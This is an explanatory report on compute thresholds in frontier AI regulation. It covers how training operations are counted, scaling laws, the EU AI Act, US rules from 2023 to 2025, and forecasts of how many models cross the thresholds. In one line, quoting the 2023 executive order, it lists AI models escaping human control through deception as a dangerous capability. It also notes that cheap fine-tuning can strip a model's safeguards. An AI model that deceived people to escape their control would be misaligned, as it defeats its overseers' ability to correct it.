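# Compute thresholds for frontier AI regulation and safety margins for future post-training gains

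## What training compute is and why laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to decide which models need extra oversight. They set an amount, usually called a compute threshold, above which a model's developer takes on duties such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one of 10^26.

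A model's training compute figure depends on which operations are counted, so it is less precise than it looks. Developers also keep improving their models after the largest part of training is over, often with few additional operations.

### Operations and the stages of training

Most of the operations in training a model are additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers. Computers usually store decimals in this format, as a whole number scaled by a power of some base, so that 12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3. One such operation is a FLOP. Sara Hooker (2024) explains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. The total is the same whatever chips the developer uses, which is one reason regulators like it.

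Training compute is a total number of operations, while chip makers advertise the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The two have nearly identical abbreviations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rate to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^25, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week or 1,000 for about a year, and a threshold on total compute would treat both runs the same.

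A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model receives trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gains general knowledge by learning to predict each one from those before it. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A single run takes very little computation compared with training. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took as many operations as running it a trillion times. With hundreds of millions of users, though, inference can take far more computation in total than training did.

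Training can itself involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write answers before they can be scored, and many developers use one model to write training text, called synthetic data, for another.

### Estimating the total

A developer can estimate pre-training compute before starting. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put the cost at about 6N operations per token. For D tokens:

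C ≈ 6 × N × D

Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 operations

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this rarely matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8×10^25 operations and the detailed count gave 4.06×10^25. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N is the number in use.

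Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 of them would finish the invented model's pre-training in about 87 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found an average difference of a factor of about 1.4.

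Pre-training is not the end of the bill for the invented model. Its developer spends another 2×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, and had already spent 1×10^25 on having a second model write synthetic data. (If that second model also has 500 billion parameters, each token costs it about 10^12 operations, so the budget pays for some ten trillion tokens.)

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
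|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1×10^25 | 9×10^25 |

This model's training compute is between 10^25 and 10^26 whether the total includes only pre-training (6×10^25) or every stage (9×10^25). If every stage were a fifth larger, pre-training would come to 7.2×10^25 and the full total to 10.8×10^25. A law with a 10^26 threshold would then cover the model if it counted every stage, but not if it counted only pre-training.

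### What scaling laws found

The reason to expect a link between operations and ability comes from experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. As compute grew, loss fell along a smooth curve, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When developers divide the compute well between model size and data, the curve is

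L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant fitted to the results. Regularities of this kind are known as scaling laws.

The exponent is small, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent. The improvement depends on the ratio between two amounts of compute, not the difference, which makes a factor of ten a natural step for a threshold. It is also a practical step. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a tenfold increase took about a year and a half. A measurement error of a factor of 1.4 matters little compared with a factor of ten.

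However, the curve has no kink where models become dangerous, so the scaling laws cannot justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 in particular. Hooker complains that none of the policies using these numbers includes a reason for choosing them over larger or smaller ones.

The scaling laws are also only fits to past data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes them as local empirical models, not a universal theorem, and notes that their slopes differ from one experimental setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. But two years later, experiments on more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on this principle,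 outperformed the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute.

The same number of operations can produce noticeably different models. The rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many developers now use far more, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run. The invented model has 40 tokens per parameter. At 20, the same 6×10^25 operations would have trained a model with about 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens.

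### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that a regulator cannot examine every model closely, so it needs an easy way to find, early on, the few that deserve scrutiny. They think training compute is the best measure available for this.

Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with greater ability. Compute is also a single number that developers can easily calculate. They know it early, because runs on tens of thousands of chips are planned in advance, so some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, can begin during training. Cloud companies can check a reported figure against their own records of chip use without learning how the model works.

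Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark calculates that 10^25 operations on H100 chips cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, in 2024 prices, plus another 50% for bugs and failed runs. Few university groups spend close to that much on one model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, puts this advantage first and calls thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. But Heim and Koessler note that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms.

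The alternatives to training compute are worse for this purpose. Tests of what a model can do are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they require a trained model and a lot of work, and a developer might adjust a score on one benchmark without changing the model much. The number of users is unknown until release, though European law uses it elsewhere. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they pose. That rule can be useful even if platforms don't become dangerous at exactly 45 million users.

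The case for using compute depends mostly on its correlation with capability, which Heim and Koessler acknowledge is also the most disputed part. They describe compute as correlating with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect. Some capabilities appear to improve suddenly as loss falls gradually, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

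### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

Critics see this concession as close to the whole problem. Hooker wrote her essay while heading the research lab at Cohere, which trains language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers, restates much of the essay in plainer terms. Better data, better training methods and new network designs raise a model's ability with little or no extra training compute. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

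These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters, not training compute. By the 6ND formula, training a small model on a lot of text can take as many operations as training a much larger one on little. That probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. The underlying trend is real, and defenders of thresholds do not deny it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

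The link between ability and risk is weaker than the link between compute and ability. A threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Cohere compares this to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage is safer in a refrigerator than in a dangling live wire. Models of biological sequences also typically need far less compute than language models, though some of the most serious concerns about misuse involve biology.

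Another objection is that developers can game a threshold. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and she points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from outside Cohere, adds that any threshold gives developers another incentive to find ways of using less compute.

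Heim and Koessler argue that, with a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to evade regulation gets a less capable model, and so loses what made the model worth regulating. They regard algorithmic improvements as ordinary progress that would have happened anyway. Their argument seems right for a rule that counts all operations, but it is less convincing for a rule that counts only some, because a developer can then move work into an uncounted stage and lose little capability. Erben and colleagues similarly warn that each legal definition of compute rewards designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

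The main reply to the critics concerns what a threshold is for. Pistillo and colleagues want it to serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Crossing the line does not make a model dangerous in the eyes of the law. It obliges the developer to report the model and test it, and the results then inform what safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) divides the work in the same way, with compute as the initial filter and separate thresholds for capability and risk. (These works overlap in authorship. Lennart Heim is an author of three of the papers in favour, so their agreement is worth less than three independent verdicts.)

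If that is the threshold's purpose, catching a harmless model is a tolerable mistake. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of registration, which places very little burden on a developer and gives the government much more information about who is building what. A rule restricting how developers release models would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and a crude proxy would be much harder to defend in that case. Full safety testing falls somewhere between the two.

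The reply does much less to address dangerous models that stay below the threshold. The filter triggers no tests for these models, and the threshold does not require their developers to find out whether they are dangerous. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update their thresholds and to add other measures where compute becomes less informative. Cohere grants that thresholds are not "entirely without merit". The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and largely about how long a fixed threshold can keep identifying the right models.

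### What to count, and how much room to leave

That depends on two choices. The first is which operations to count, and Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent, and developers and their customers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a burden. A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Post-training can also be a much larger share than 1 percent. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about a fifth of its training compute in post-training. For the invented model, the total is 6×10^25 operations if only pre-training counts and 9×10^25 if the rest is included.

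The other choice is how much room to leave for later improvement. A threshold set exactly where models become dangerous is too high as soon as someone finds a way to improve an existing model. Heim and Koessler propose a margin for this, citing estimates that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as up to five to twenty times as much training compute. Extra computation during use has a similar effect. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), enough of it might let a model below a threshold match models above it, and a threshold that included this computation would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. If a new technique improved the invented model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, it would perform like a model pre-trained with 3×10^26 operations, three times the higher legal threshold, but its official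 count might hardly change.

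## The American 10^26 threshold, 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into American policy on October 30, 2023. Over the next fifteen months, a California bill and a federal export control also used it. The governor vetoed the bill, and the export control lasted four months. None of the three is in force today. All three started from the same number, but each treated later training of an existing model differently, which shows how much a threshold depends on the wording around it.

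### Executive Order 14110

The order defined its subject, "dual-use foundation models", mainly by ability. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data and works in many contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still met the definition. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained why in notes published the same week (CNAS, 2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training is often enough to modify it and strip out its safeguards.

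The definition therefore left room for improvements after pre-training. It was hard to apply in advance, though, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers. Including them presumably kept developers from escaping the count by changing number formats.)

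Companies above the threshold had to report to the government their current and planned training runs, how they protected those runs, who held the finished model's weights (the parameters set by training), and the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behavior. The order did not restrict training or release.

Commerce sent companies a first survey on January 26, 2024, and later proposed quarterly reports. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, the proposal covered companies that intended to exceed the threshold as well as those that already had. Covering the first group mattered more because no model was known to be above 10^26 at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). About 20 appeared to be above 10^25.

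For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. At the price Clark gives for training compute, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, so the threshold could apply to models trained by an ordinary university laboratory. The order's drafters evidently did not think one number suited every kind of model.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster housed in a single data center, with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 percent of their peak. The 20,000 chips that trained the invented model are a fifth as fast and would take about 145 days, so a developer could cross the model threshold without owning a reportable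 cluster. A further provision, on foreign customers who rent American cloud computers, applied only if a training run met both the model and cluster thresholds, so it would not have covered a foreign customer who used the smaller cluster for 145 days.

The order does not specify which stages of training count towards 10^26, and Pistillo and Villalobos call the status of fine-tuning unclear. The invented model is below the threshold whichever stages count. The version with every stage a fifth larger would cross it only if both reinforcement learning and synthetic data counted. Its developer could have reasonably argued against reporting it, because published compute estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. The "easily modified" clause shows that the drafters knew easy changes could make a model dangerous, but the interim threshold made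 no allowance for them.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Some tasks in a 2026 order resemble those in the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the newer order seeks voluntary oversight and does not require licensing.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, attached much heavier duties than the executive order to the same threshold, so an error in the threshold would have mattered more. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass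 casualties from a weapon made with the model's help. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

A model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Harned's law-firm article, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites Clark's estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million to $100 million, so in 2024 a model just over the operations threshold might still have missed the cost threshold. The invented model falls below both thresholds. If every stage were a fifth larger, it would exceed the operations threshold if all stages counted, but it would cost between $76 million and $108 million and so might still fall below the cost threshold.

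The cost condition also made the threshold rise over time. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, as Heim and Koessler report, the same money buys 2.9×10^26 two years later. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts except for a yearly inflation adjustment. If the agency had learned that a new post-training technique made models trained with 5×10^25 operations dangerous, it could have lowered the number of operations, but those models would have stayed exempt because they would have cost only about $35 million to train.

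The bill addressed changes to an existing model more carefully than the executive order did. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives, like the original model, did not pose unreasonable risks. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software also counted as derivatives.

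This part of the bill has a gap. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as one made with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but again at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, a version fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars is neither a new covered model nor a derivative, though this is the kind of change Scharre described. A court might have read the text less literally. Regardless of how a derivative was defined, the bill's testing rules required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning at any price, access to tools or data, and the removal of safeguards.

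That was a sensible way to deal with later gains, but the 3×10^25 line applied only to fine-tuning models that were already covered, not smaller ones. If another company fine-tuned the invented model with 3×10^25 more operations, the model's pre-training, reinforcement learning and new fine-tuning would add up to 1.1×10^26. As under the executive order, it is unclear whether that would count as a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

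According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an earlier draft of the bill, from May 2024, covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, fewer operations would have been enough to bring a model under the law. But developers would have had to predict, before training, how their model would compare with a hypothetical model from 2024. The final bill replaced this test with a number developers could calculate, which removed the automatic adjustment.

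Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on the system's actual risks, which is close to Hooker's objection. California nevertheless used the 10^26 threshold again a year later in SB 53, a lighter law.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again, this time for export control. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The bureau reasoned that thieves would target the weights, because the designs and code of AI models are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while new weights require another training run.

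The control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's legal analysis, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporting the weights to any country required a license. Companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen partner countries and territories were exempt if they met security conditions. The bureau would presume denial for companies from anywhere else. The firm thought the control affected no existing model, because 10^26 was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced ones.

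This framework did specify what to count. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that "operations" included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data. By that definition, the invented model's total is 8×10^25 operations. Generating synthetic data may or may not count as collecting data, and if every stage used a fifth more compute, this would determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

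| Rule | Stages counted | Invented model | Same model, every stage a fifth larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Not specified | Below: at most 9×10^25 | 7.2×10^25 to 10.8×10^25, depending on the reading |
| SB 1047 | Not specified | Below on operations and cost | Unclear on operations and cost |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Pre-training and later training | Below: 8×10^25, or 9×10^25 with synthetic data | 9.6×10^25, or 10.8×10^25 with synthetic data |

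The framework did not control open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. According to Perkins Coie, when a company trained such a model further and kept the result private, the framework controlled the result only if the added training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. For any model above 10^26 operations, 25 percent of the total is more than 2.5×10^25, so the percentage limit applied.

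If a company adds 5×10^25 operations to an open model trained with 6×10^25, the addition is 45 percent of the total and the framework controls the result. The same addition to an open model trained with 3×10^26 is only 14 percent of the total, so the result can be exported freely, although it is probably the more capable of the two. The percentage test is defensible for export control, since foreign rivals already have the open model and would gain only the improvement, but it is a poor measure of danger.

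Foreign data centers that wanted American chips under the framework's approval program faced a similar limit. The rule, as copied in the AI policy archive AGORA (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), allowed them to fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 percent of the operations used in its original training. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5×10^25, close to California's 3×10^25. A controlled model made abroad with American chips stayed subject to the controls after fine-tuning or after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run.

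All these provisions measured the size of the added training, not its effect, so a small amount of very effective reinforcement learning would not have triggered any of them.

The framework's other novelty was a line that could move. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take, at a minimum, to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold was therefore

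the larger of 10^26 and C_open

where C_open is that minimum. If matching the best open model took 3×10^26 operations, the threshold would be 3×10^26. There is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download something as good.

C_open is an estimate of the least compute that would have been enough to train the open model, not the amount its developer actually used, and it falls as methods improve. An impressive open model might therefore not change the threshold if its developer had found a way to train it with little compute. A closed model with the same abilities, trained less efficiently with 1.2×10^26 operations, would then have remained controlled even though the open model was freely available.

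The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, so nobody found out how well the bureau could estimate C_open.

### Fixed and moving lines

Without such a mechanism, a fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this increase and compares it with the number of models covered by a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far.

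They used 296 entries, from 2017 to 2023, in a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. They first projected the total compute used for AI. They estimated growth of 6.3 times a year from the database and 3.4 times from a separate forecast, and gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They also assumed that the largest run each year would receive between 5 and 50 percent of this training compute. They divided the rest among models of different sizes in the proportions of earlier years, when each tenfold step up in size received about ten times as much compute in total. A program then drew models at random until the compute for each size ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

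The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

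The last row is flat, and this follows almost directly from the assumptions. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90 percent of a year's training compute. Suppose the largest run takes 16 percent (the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale) and the average model in this group is 0.4 times as large. The number of models is then about

0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14

Total compute cancels out of the calculation, so it can grow fourfold every year without changing the answer. The answer does depend on how concentrated the industry is. The same formula would give four or five models if the largest run used half of all training compute, and 45 if it used 5 percent.

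The rows also differ less than they seem to, because the top two are running totals and the last counts each year separately. The last row's medians add up to 60 models over four years, compared with 81 above 10^26. The gap does widen, however, with the median total above 10^26 rising by 34 in 2028 alone.

Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90 percent ranges, but this is limited evidence because they fitted the method to data from those same years. Later counts are a fairer test. In April 2025 Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25, including six from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast but well inside the range. Two models had passed 10^26, up from none known at the end of 2024. That pace would give about seven by December 2025, the same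 as the median, but two models are very little to go on. The ranges for the end of 2026 are also wide enough to include counts far from the median. So far the forecast looks reasonable, and perhaps a little low for 10^25.

The number of regulated models could differ from these totals, however. The totals include some models that developers release only in China, and image and video generators that European law may not cover. They leave out companies that might take on legal duties by modifying someone else's model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, gives the database's definition of training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, so the forecast does not exactly match any rule that counts only pre-training or that includes synthetic data.

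The federal rules behind the 10^26 forecast are gone, so the forecast now matters mainly for state laws. The 10^25 forecast matters directly for the EU, whose regulators may have to deal with well over a hundred models by 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would find 15 new models a year much easier to handle. But Kumar and Manning note that whether a fixed or relative threshold is better depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after larger models appear, unless society's defenses have improved. A fixed threshold still covers that model.

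A fixed threshold is also easier to plan for. Under a relative threshold, a developer's duties depend on the size of its competitors' largest training runs, which may be secret. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this problem by having a regulator measure the largest model at the start of a period, say three months, and apply the resulting threshold to every model trained during that period.

Neither a fixed nor a relative threshold accounts for gains made after a model's compute has been counted. Suppose the largest run so far used 2×10^26 operations. A relative threshold at a tenth of that, 2×10^25, would cover the invented model, while a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not. But if the largest run grew four- to fivefold a year, the relative threshold would pass the invented model's 6×10^25 operations of pre-training in about nine months. A post-training technique worth a fivefold increase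 in compute could then arrive just after the rule stopped covering the model.

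## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations and the rules for counting them

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American figure and is still in force. The Act says little about how to count operations, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which operations to include, how to estimate them, and what happens when another company trains a finished model further. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. However, they show how the Commission, the EU's executive body and the only authority that can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, intends to apply it.

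### The presumption and how a provider can contest it

The Act's rules for models have two levels. The lower level covers every general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model's provider is the company that offers it in the EU under its own name. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

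The upper level is for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 55, their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model is in this level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but a provider can try to show that its model does not.

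Article 52(1) gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or they learn that it will. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. Erben and colleagues proposed similar timing, when a developer commits resources to pre-training. The invented model's pre-training plan alone comes to 6×10^25 operations, so its provider would have to notify the Commission about three months before pre-training finished. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep track of the model's compute for as long as the model exists.

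Article 52(2) lets the provider argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can offer benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that the model will be less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, since it considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

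That condition could cover some later gains. Suppose the Commission exempts a model partly because its benchmark scores are far below the leaders', and a new reinforcement learning method then closes most of the gap. Because the exemption relied on those scores, the provider would have to notify the Commission again, however few operations the method took.

The standard for an exemption also moves, because the Commission's view of what counts as "high-impact capabilities" changes as the most advanced models improve. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a new model with 1.2×10^25 operations has a better case each year. This makes the fixed threshold work a little like the relative thresholds that Kumar and Manning studied, but only for individual models whose providers request an exemption.

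### Models below the threshold

The Commission can move a model into the upper level even if its compute is below 10^25 operations, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models already there (Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4)). It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include compute, benchmark results, the tools a model can use and its number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months (Article 52(5)).

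Designation is the Act's most direct way to address a model that becomes much more capable through improvements that require little compute, but the Commission must first learn of the improvement. According to the guidelines, only the compute rules currently trigger the duty to notify, so a provider whose model reaches frontier capability with 5×10^24 operations does not have to report it.

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission change the threshold itself, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole Act. The Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for such changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they yield more capability from the same number of operations, but the growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it.

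### What changed in 2026

The threshold did not change in 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is in use, still listed the 10^25 presumption as in force in September. The EU amended the Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), but the main delays in that law concern "high-risk AI systems", a separate category based on a system's purpose rather than its compute. An independent legal guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes and concludes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2, 2025.

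For the first year that providers' duties applied, the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Articles 91 to 93 let it demand information, test a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

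The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. The July amendment requires it to give its AI Office, which supervises the models, enough permanent technical experts. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, so the workload is already substantial.

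### What goes into the total

Recital 111 of the Act describes cumulative training compute as the computation used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule, with some exceptions, that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

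Two of these concern other models used in training. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often scores the answers of the model being trained.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples |
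| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but its compute counts because it updates the model's parameters. The compute used to generate the model's answers during reinforcement learning should also count, since the model could not learn without them. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the reward model counts, because the exception mentions only training that model.

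If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations behind all 100. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other text on the internet.

For the invented model, everything counts as long as the synthetic data stays private, so the total is 9×10^25 operations. That is nine times the threshold, and pre-training alone is six times, so the details of the counting rules don't affect its status. They would matter for a model that used 12% as much compute at every stage. Its total would be 1.08×10^25, just above the threshold. If its developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 9.6×10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the model would be the same. Publishing the data would help competitors, which should discourage this, but for some developers it would probably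 be less of a burden than the full set of duties.

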